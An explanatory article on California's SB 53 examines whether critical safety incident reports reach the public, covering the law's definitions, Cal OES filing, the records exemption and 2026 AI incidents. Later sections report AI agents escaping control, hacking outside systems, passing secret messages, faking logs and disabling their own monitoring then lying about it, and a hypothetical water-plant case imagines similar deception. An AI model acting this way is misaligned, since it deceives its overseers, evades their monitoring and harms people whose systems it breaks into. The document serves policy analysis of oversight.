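# Will AI incident reports under California's SB 53 be made public?

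## What the claim says and what the law makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It requires the companies that build these models to report a few kinds of serious event, called critical safety incidents, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public will not get to see these reports, contrary to the claim at issue. They are exempt from the Public Records Act, the California law that lets anyone request records from state agencies, and SB 53 provides only for a yearly Cal OES report with anonymized, aggregated information, beginning in 2027. The claim comes from confusing the incident reports with other documents that SB 53 does require companies to publish, about how they assess and manage risk.

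### Whom the law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the law. Newsom had vetoed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency and reporting.

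As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In practice, the large developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

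Most of the publishing duties apply only to large developers. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but only a large one faces a civil penalty (up to $1 million per violation) for failing to report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on another term, catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack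 or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

With that in place, the California Legislature lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Tampering with or theft of model weights.** Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or alters or extracts them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
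2. **Catastrophic harm.** The wording is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the natural reading, the harm has to reach the scale in the definition above.
3. **Loss of control.** The model escapes control, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

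Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it injures at least one person. Deception is the only category that can cover an event in which no harm has yet occurred, and it applies only if the deception targets the developer's controls and the catastrophic risk has gone up.

Summaries of the law tend to leave out parts of its definition of a reportable incident. Wiener's own press releases gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples but left out the condition about injury. The note from Davis Wright Tremaine lists the three categories that require harm but omits deception.

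There are probably far fewer reports that the public cannot read than the phrase "AI incident reports" suggests. When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for recommendations on widening the law's definition of a reportable incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. The recommendations came out on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them. These are proposals, and the 2025 definition still stands.

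### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

SB 53 creates five kinds of disclosure. Developers post two of them on their websites, and the other three go to the state or stay within protected channels.

| Document | Who makes it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Developer's website | Yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days |
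| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Developer's website | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery for developers |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
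| Covered employee's report | Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act | No fixed date |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The framework is the most substantial public document. In it, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which is one of the ten required topics. Anyone can read a company's plan for handling an incident, but the report on an actual incident goes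 to Cal OES.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller developer's report is fairly short and gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how far third parties took part. They can include all this in the "system card" or "model card" that many of them already publish.

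Developers may redact both public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They do not need the state's approval first. But they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

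Incident reports, which are confidential, are short. The Cal OES form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

The public might care just as much about the internal-use risk summary, which covers catastrophic risks from a company's use of its own models internally, possibly before release. A large developer must send that summary to Cal OES but doesn't have to publish it, whereas it must publish a summary of its risk assessments for each model it releases. Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

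Employees' reports may never leave the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. Employees can instead report to the Attorney General. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the rest of the law. It covers models below the computing threshold, and for unauthorized access to weights it counts property damage as well as injury.

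SB 53 does require the leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks, and they can be fined if they don't. Before 2026 they published these frameworks voluntarily and, as McKay pointed out in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, sometimes fell behind their own commitments. SB 53 also does not stop a company from publishing its own account of an incident, since the Public Records Act exemption applies to the report that the state holds. The law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) describes California as the first state to require "public, standardized safety disclosures". That is a fair description of the frameworks and transparency reports, but not of everything a company has to report.

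### How the misreading arises

A reader who knows only that a "transparency" act requires incident reports has some reason to expect those reports to be public. A close reading of the legislative findings at the start of SB 53 clarifies the matter a little. One finding, in a passage about companies' safety frameworks, states that mandatory reporting is necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The next finding, on critical safety incidents, states that the purpose is to inform "public authorities".

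That distinction is missing from the state's own reporting page. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the line about the government and the public, then links to a portal where developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" critical safety incidents. The page offers no way to look up reports that others have submitted.

Senator Scott Wiener's press releases are a likelier source of confusion, because they directly contrast public and private disclosure. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the largest companies would have to "publicly disclose" their safety protocols and "report" the most critical incidents to the Attorney General, the recipient in that version of the bill. "Publicly" applies only to "disclose", but a reader could easily take it to apply to "report" as well.

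Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, contrasts SB 53 with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It says that companies disclose their "safety and security plans and protocols" privately to a government agency under the EU law, while SB 53's disclosures are more high-level but must be "posted publicly" "to ensure greater accountability". That comparison covers only plans and protocols. The next paragraph, which begins "In addition", describes a "world-first requirement that companies disclose safety incidents" involving deceptive AI behavior, and says at the end that companies would disclose them to Cal OES. SB 53 therefore treats incidents much as the release describes Europe treating safety plans, with a private filing to a government agency, though someone skimming could easily take "posted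 publicly" to cover both paragraphs.

Davis Wright Tremaine makes the same comparison with the EU more carefully in its note, applying it only to transparency reports. The firm also states explicitly that incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act.

News coverage often compressed the two duties into one sentence. The Star's *US state enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* (2025), from 30 September, said companies must "publicly disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents". Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* said they must "publish public documents" on safety and "report any dangerous circumstances", without naming a recipient in that sentence. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* said they must "admit any critical safety incidents", which sounds rather like a public admission. McKay named Cal OES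 as the recipient of incident reports, but later called the requirement to disclose deceptive behavior "probably good to know", as though readers would learn of it. The think tank Brookings also named the right recipient, but wrote that developers must "disclose" incidents to Cal OES, a verb used elsewhere in discussions of SB 53 for publishing a document on a website.

These sentences are ambiguous at worst. No news story, law-firm note or post has turned up that states outright that incident reports will be public, so the claim looks more like an easy inference from loose wording than a widespread error.

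Many writers distinguished the duty to publish frameworks from the duty to report incidents. StateScoop described companies publicly disclosing frameworks and reporting major incidents "to state authorities", and the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* uses "publish" for the first duty and "report" for the second. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) told clients in October that Cal OES would release anonymized, aggregated information starting in 2027.

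The news outlet CalMatters gave the clearest account for general readers in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It reported that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility", that the public cannot get the contents of incident reports through records requests, and that the anonymized report due in 2027 will not reveal which models were involved. Its one error on this point was to say that the state "will" share the reports with legislators and the governor, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

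## What happens to an incident report after it is filed

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, governs nearly everything that happens to an incident report. It covers the filing, the state's review, the exemption from the Public Records Act and the annual report.

### Filing with Cal OES

Cal OES can ask for more than the four items the form must cover. But the California Legislature did not require developers to name the model, explain the cause, say how many people were hurt or describe what they have done to prevent a repeat, so a complete report could fit on one page.

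A developer has 15 days to file a report after it discovers an incident, even if the incident began months earlier. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *State AI Safety Laws*, a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. If the developer learns more after filing, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, reports about models below the computing threshold.

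At least one professional guide, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) from the California legal publisher CEB, wrongly says that developers report incidents to the Attorney General. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis described a reporting system under the Attorney General, so the guide may be based on an old draft of the bill.

Cal OES receives the reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal also takes internal-use risk summaries. Developers and members of the public can reach it from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page or the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The Department of Technology has a separate form for comments on the law's definitions, and warns people not to put confidential information in it.

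### The 24-hour notice

The 24-hour notice about an imminent risk to life goes to "an authority" suited to the nature of the incident, such as the police. Cal OES might be the right one in some cases, but the law doesn't name it here. The law firm Goodwin and the think tank Brookings both mistakenly describe the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for reporting to Cal OES, while KPMG describes the rule correctly.

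It is less clear whether a developer that has warned the police must also file with Cal OES. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and a lawyer could argue that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. The more natural reading is that both duties apply, because the 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident" and Cal OES could otherwise miss the most dangerous events. A cautious developer would file with Cal OES even after warning the police.

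### Review and onward transmission

Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The law sets no deadline for a review, doesn't define what a review involves, and doesn't require Cal OES to reply to whoever filed the report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53.

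Section 22757.13 also does not give Cal OES any power to make a company act on an incident. Recommendations that California's governor released in November 2026 would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they are not yet law.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They can send a report despite those risks, but they don't have to send it to anyone. The list of recipients leaves out local governments, other states, foreign governments and other AI companies, whose models might have the same flaw.

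### What the Public Records Act exemption changes

Anyone can ask a California state or local agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency normally has ten days to decide whether it holds records that it must release, and can take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency generally has to release the rest. A requester who is refused can sue, and if the agency loses, it pays the requester's legal fees.

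Subdivision (f) of section 22757.13 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. A journalist can still request a report, but Cal OES can refuse without having to weigh the public interest in that incident or prepare a redacted copy. The exemption covers incident reports from both developers and the public, as well as employees' reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models.

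California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits access to public records. The justification at the end of SB 53 is that making these documents public might endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. It doesn't mention trade secrets, although the rules on transmission and on the annual report do.

### The limits of the exemption

The exemption probably allows Cal OES to withhold an incident report without forbidding it to release one. California courts generally read exemptions in the Public Records Act this way. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeals court explained that the exemptions do not themselves prohibit disclosure. SB 53 calls incident reports "exempt", not "confidential", and has no penalty for an official who releases one.

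Cal OES could therefore probably publish a report unless another law, such as one protecting trade secrets, prohibited it. A developer might sue to block the release on that ground, since *Marken* also allows such suits. Cal OES has little reason to publish, though, because it has invited companies to file confidentially. It also couldn't easily give a report to only one journalist, because an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to refuse it to others. It keeps that right if it shares the record with another agency that agrees to keep it confidential.

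The law is stricter about reports on internal use. The need-to-know limit on access applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". That phrase appears in a passage about risk summaries, but it is broad enough to cover an incident report that its author has marked as involving internal use.

The exemption applies only to reports submitted to Cal OES, so it doesn't cover a 24-hour notice to the police. The police could often withhold the notice under a separate exemption for investigation records, but they usually have to release some basic facts, such as the time and nature of a call for help. If the developer notified the FBI instead, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply.

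As worded, the exemption also does not cover Cal OES's own records about the reports. A log of how many reports have come in, or an email about one of them, is not "a report of a critical safety incident". Other exemptions might protect such records, but Cal OES would have to argue that they apply.

The same words may not cover reports on events that turn out not to be critical safety incidents. Pho reported that the state placed the attack on Hugging Face below the reporting threshold. If a developer had filed a report on a similar event out of caution, a requester could argue that no critical safety incident took place and that the exemption therefore doesn't apply. The state constitution supports that argument because it requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly. But the report could contain the kind of sensitive detail that the Legislature wanted to protect. I would not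 expect a court to find this easy, and I found no ruling on subdivision (f).

The Public Records Act binds only agencies, so a victim or the developer can describe an incident publicly unless a contract or another law prevents it. Someone who sues a developer over an injury can also demand the report as evidence, because an exemption from the Act does not create a privilege in court. The developer or the state may still object on other grounds or ask the judge to seal the report.

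The Attorney General must bring a civil action to recover a penalty for failing to report an incident, and court filings are normally public. A company that hides an incident could therefore have more details about it become public than a company that reports on time.

The Legislature has its own open-records law and is not subject to the Public Records Act. SB 53 doesn't require legislators to keep the reports they receive secret, so a legislator could probably discuss one at a hearing. Cal OES can make this less likely by asking for confidentiality before it sends a copy, or by not sending one.

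### The annual report

SB 53 requires the information in the yearly report to be "anonymized and aggregated" but defines neither word. In ordinary use, "anonymized" means readers can't tell which company or person was involved, and "aggregated" means they get totals or patterns instead of an account of each case.

Cal OES must then leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from releasing. If a model found a new way to defeat monitoring software, for example, Cal OES might have to omit the method even if describing it wouldn't identify the developer.

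The annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If a member of the public reports an incident and Cal OES never reviews that report, the incident won't be included unless a developer also reports it.

The law requires Cal OES to "produce" the annual report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, but doesn't require it to publish anything. The public should still be able to get the report. The state's online register of reports that agencies must send the Legislature has an entry for this one, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with space for a link to the document. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page also lists many of its past reports, including several on the work of the Cybersecurity Integration Center. If the annual report appears in neither place, anyone can request it under the Public Records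 Act, because subdivision (f) doesn't exempt it.

The register lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 it showed no filing. Cal OES has been slow to finish some other reports. A California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a bill on the reviews that follow disasters, counted 23 unfinished Cal OES reviews, some dating from 2017. A legislator told the news outlet LAist that the review of the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires began. These reviews are much bigger than a summary of a few short filings, so they are only weak evidence that the summary will be late.

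No 2026 law appears to have amended section 22757.13. The legal database Counsel Stack's May copy has the original wording. Newsom later signed two AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, according to a November description by the Governor of California. In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom was planning an executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. Such an order would prepare for changes in the law without rewriting the section.

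### When a federal rule can replace the filing

A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead of reporting incidents to Cal OES. Under subdivisions (h) to (j), Cal OES can adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The federal standards for reporting incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. They must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but they don't have to require any report to California.

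A developer that wants to follow federal standards as a substitute declares this to Cal OES. If it then breaks those standards, it violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw a federal rule's designation as a substitute if the rule no longer qualifies.

The change could give the public even less information from California. The reports could go to a federal agency, under federal disclosure rules, and might not appear in the annual report, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

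Congress could also remove California's system without asking developers to opt in. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override state rules on incident reporting, including SB 53. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a sufficiently restrictive military contract might prevent an incident from being reported to Cal OES at all.

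### An invented incident, from discovery to annual report

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional large developer, uses an unreleased model to run its own software. On 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been faking the logs they use to monitor it. The fake logs hid that it had broken into the control system of a city water plant, where it could change the chemical doses and poison thousands of people. Nobody has been hurt, but the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, so Larkfield must report the incident. Because lives are in imminent danger, the 24-hour duty also applies.

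| Date | Event | Who can read about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Larkfield discovers the deception | Larkfield's staff |
| By 2 March | Larkfield warns the city police | The police; the public may be able to get some basic facts from them |
| By 16 March | Larkfield files with Cal OES | Cal OES staff, perhaps only those with a need to know |
| April | Larkfield chooses to amend its report, having found a second plant | The same staff |
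| May | Cal OES sends copies to the Governor and a federal agency | Those two offices as well |
| June | A journalist requests the report, and Cal OES refuses | No one new |
| January 2028 | Cal OES produces its annual report | Anyone, but without the company's name or an account of the case |

The journalist in June has other options. The city's water department is a public agency, and its own records of the break-in are not reports to Cal OES, so it would need a different exemption to withhold them. It might withhold some for security reasons. Workers at the plant may be willing to talk, and Larkfield can publish its own account at any time.

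If nobody makes the incident public sooner, the public waits about ten months for a sentence or two in the annual report. It could wait another year if Cal OES finishes its review too late to include the incident in that report.

### Two incidents in one year

Suppose that Cal OES reviews only two incidents in 2027, one from Larkfield and one from a competitor, and that only five companies could plausibly have filed. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a total of two is quite possible.

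If the annual report gives only the total, both companies are protected but the public learns almost nothing. Suppose Cal OES adds that one incident involved a model in internal use that reached a public water system. Anyone who saw local news about the plant could then connect it to the incident, and if the news named Larkfield, the incident would no longer be anonymous. Even without news coverage, a detail such as the month or the type of model could narrow five candidates to one or two.

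Larkfield can work out more from the totals than the public can. The totals cover only two incidents, and Larkfield reported one of them, so it can subtract its own and what remains describes its competitor's.

Statistical agencies often withhold small counts, commonly those below about ten, to protect confidentiality. If Cal OES did the same, it might report "fewer than ten incidents" every year for a long time. Cumulative totals wouldn't help much, since readers could subtract the previous year's figure. Cal OES could instead describe general lessons, such as the need to prevent models from accessing monitoring logs, without linking them to a specific incident. SB 53 sets no minimum count for publication and leaves that choice to Cal OES.

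A wider definition of a reportable incident would make the problem easier by bringing in more reports. If a dozen companies filed forty reports a year, Cal OES could break incidents down by type and cause with much less risk of identifying any one company.

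## How the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026

By December 2026 the public knew of many cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into computer systems or escaped their developers' control. This information came from companies, victims, journalists and the Attorney General, and none of it appears to have come from an incident report under SB 53. In the best-known case, the state's position was that no report was due.

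### The attack on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI internally tested the hacking skills of experimental models running as agents. The agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without authorization, then broke into Hugging Face's servers, in effect to steal the answers to the test. Pho, drawing on OpenAI's account and a report by the research nonprofit METR, writes that the agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

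California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who later sued OpenAI, says in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. He says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. This is a problem for any reporting system that relies on developers. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't notice an escape has nothing to file.

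OpenAI and Hugging Face announced the incident in July, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). OpenAI probably couldn't have kept it quiet for long, since the victim already knew. By early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had written to OpenAI, telling it to preserve everything related to the attack. They based their suspicion of lawbreaking on "facts already in the public record", which suggests that they knew little beyond what was already public.

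OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, and they published a report in late August. OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Pho that the researchers did a good job but that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

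Even so, the public learned far more this way than an SB 53 filing would have had to include. A developer could complete the Cal OES form without mentioning a message board or how many agents took part.

### Why the state said no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho does not report Snow's reasoning, but most of it can be inferred from the definition of a critical safety incident.

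Under SB 53, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone. The category for catastrophic harm covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that this one did damage on the scale required.

Deception is harder to rule out. An agent that fakes its logs is deceiving the company that relies on them. SB 53 makes an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, but OpenAI's agents were being evaluated for hacking. On the natural reading, the exception covers tests that try to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, which this one apparently didn't. Pho describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". If Cal OES reads it that way too, developers wouldn't have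 to report deception that happens during any kind of test.

The state has a better argument under the final condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Cal OES could say that agents cheating on a test came nowhere near causing mass casualties. But the condition concerns risk, not harm, and hundreds of agents coordinating a real cyberattack and falsifying their logs are decent evidence of higher risk. I think a developer in OpenAI's position could defend either view. The developer also decides first whether to file, and after Snow's testimony, other companies have a good reason not to file in a similar case.

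A Cal OES spokesperson told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident" they are involved in. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach but less convincing for an attack by a company's own models, since loss of control is one of the four kinds of incidents the law lists.

Senator Wiener blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the earlier and stricter bill. Wiener believes the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047", because that bill had several ways to trigger its requirements. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Gallegos didn't dispute the claim about SB 1047. Wiener shares responsibility for the narrower definition, though he was writing for a governor who had already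 vetoed the broader bill. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the companies published

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began publishing accounts of other incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered one batch. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the total had reached 19 by 16 October, and most of the incidents dated from May or June. The public therefore learned of many of them months after they happened.

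One later disclosure comes close to SB 53's deception category. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whether these cases were reportable depends on whether the agents used deception to weaken the monitoring or only lied about it afterwards, and on whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Nobody outside OpenAI and the state seems to know whether OpenAI filed a report.

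Anthropic publicly disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and found no attempt at concealment. Because the incidents involved no injuries or deception, SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report them, even confidentially. Pho writes that Meta also publicized its own incidents.

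The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company picks the cases, the timing and the level of detail. Readers of OpenAI's 19 accounts can't tell how many incidents the company did not disclose.

### What journalists and victims brought out

Some incidents became public without the developer announcing them first. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

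Press reports also supplied much of the material for a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites The New York Times for an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and the BBC for the agents' access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites ABC News for a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, and Reuters for Claude's access to Georgia vote-count data behind a paywall. ABC News attributed the Philadelphia story to officials, so the police who received the tip seem to have been a source.

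The groups also allege that the companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of cyberattacks and similar events. That is far more than the companies have described publicly, but the allegation doesn't establish how many incidents were confirmed.

An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare data portal in June, but the government itself didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An incident report filed in California might not have alerted it sooner, because foreign governments aren't among the recipients the state may send reports to under SB 53.

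### The Attorney General's suit

Bonta had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. At the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Neither claim depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

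Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. He also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

Bonta writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says it answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

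OpenAI rejects Bonta's framing. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked "constructively" with Bonta's office to share information. His account of that cooperation conflicts with the allegation of stonewalling, and a court has yet to resolve the dispute.

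OpenAI probably did give the state the figure of 80, since it could easily expose a misquotation and Pusateri's quoted remarks don't dispute the number. It is much less clear what was counted, because Bonta's introduction to the complaint doesn't define a loss of control. The cases could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to something like the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the 80 include all 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, more than 60 would have been missing from its public accounts at that point. By Bonta's account, his office couldn't get the details either, despite its subpoenas.

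### What is known about filings with Cal OES

The public knows almost nothing about the reports that Cal OES has received. No developer appears to have said publicly that it filed one. Cal OES gives no count on its portal page, and none has turned up elsewhere. There is also no known account of anyone requesting the reports and being refused.

Legislators may not know much more than the public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. Her uncertainty isn't evidence that companies are breaking the law, because Cal OES doesn't have to send incident reports to the Legislature and may have had none to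 send.

I suspect developers have filed very few reports, or none. If the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, it's hard to name another publicly known event of 2026 that clearly did, though OpenAI's October case might have. A company might still have filed out of caution, or about an incident the public has never heard of. The first annual report, due in January, may give the number. A journalist could also ask Cal OES for a tally now, since the Public Records Act exemption probably doesn't cover one.

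### Unreported incidents and unreleased reports

The public can fail to learn of an AI incident because the developer didn't have to report it, or because the state doesn't have to release the report. On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack to Cal OES. Complaints that the law keeps AI incidents secret are often about the exemption that lets the state withhold reports, but on that reading the public would have learned nothing more about this attack if the exemption had been repealed beforehand.

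If the Legislature had kept the exemption but required reports of any serious loss of control, Cal OES would have received a short account within 15 days of OpenAI's discovery. The public would still have depended on OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers for information, and perhaps later on an anonymous entry in the annual report. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which would help officials but wouldn't by itself make anything public.

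There is no confirmed case so far of the exemption keeping an incident from the public. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders can't distinguish a confidential report that nobody mentions from the absence of a report.

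## The arguments for confidentiality and for disclosure

### How the exemption entered the bill

The incident-reporting part of SB 53 comes from an expert report. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that developers report "adverse events", a term from medicine for harm that appears once a product is in use. The group said little about confidentiality. It wrote that reports "can be made confidential for the government" to protect proprietary information, and that agencies might pass anonymized findings to other companies that could use them. It also advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events, because some systems in other fields had collected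 too many useless reports, and reviewing the list regularly.

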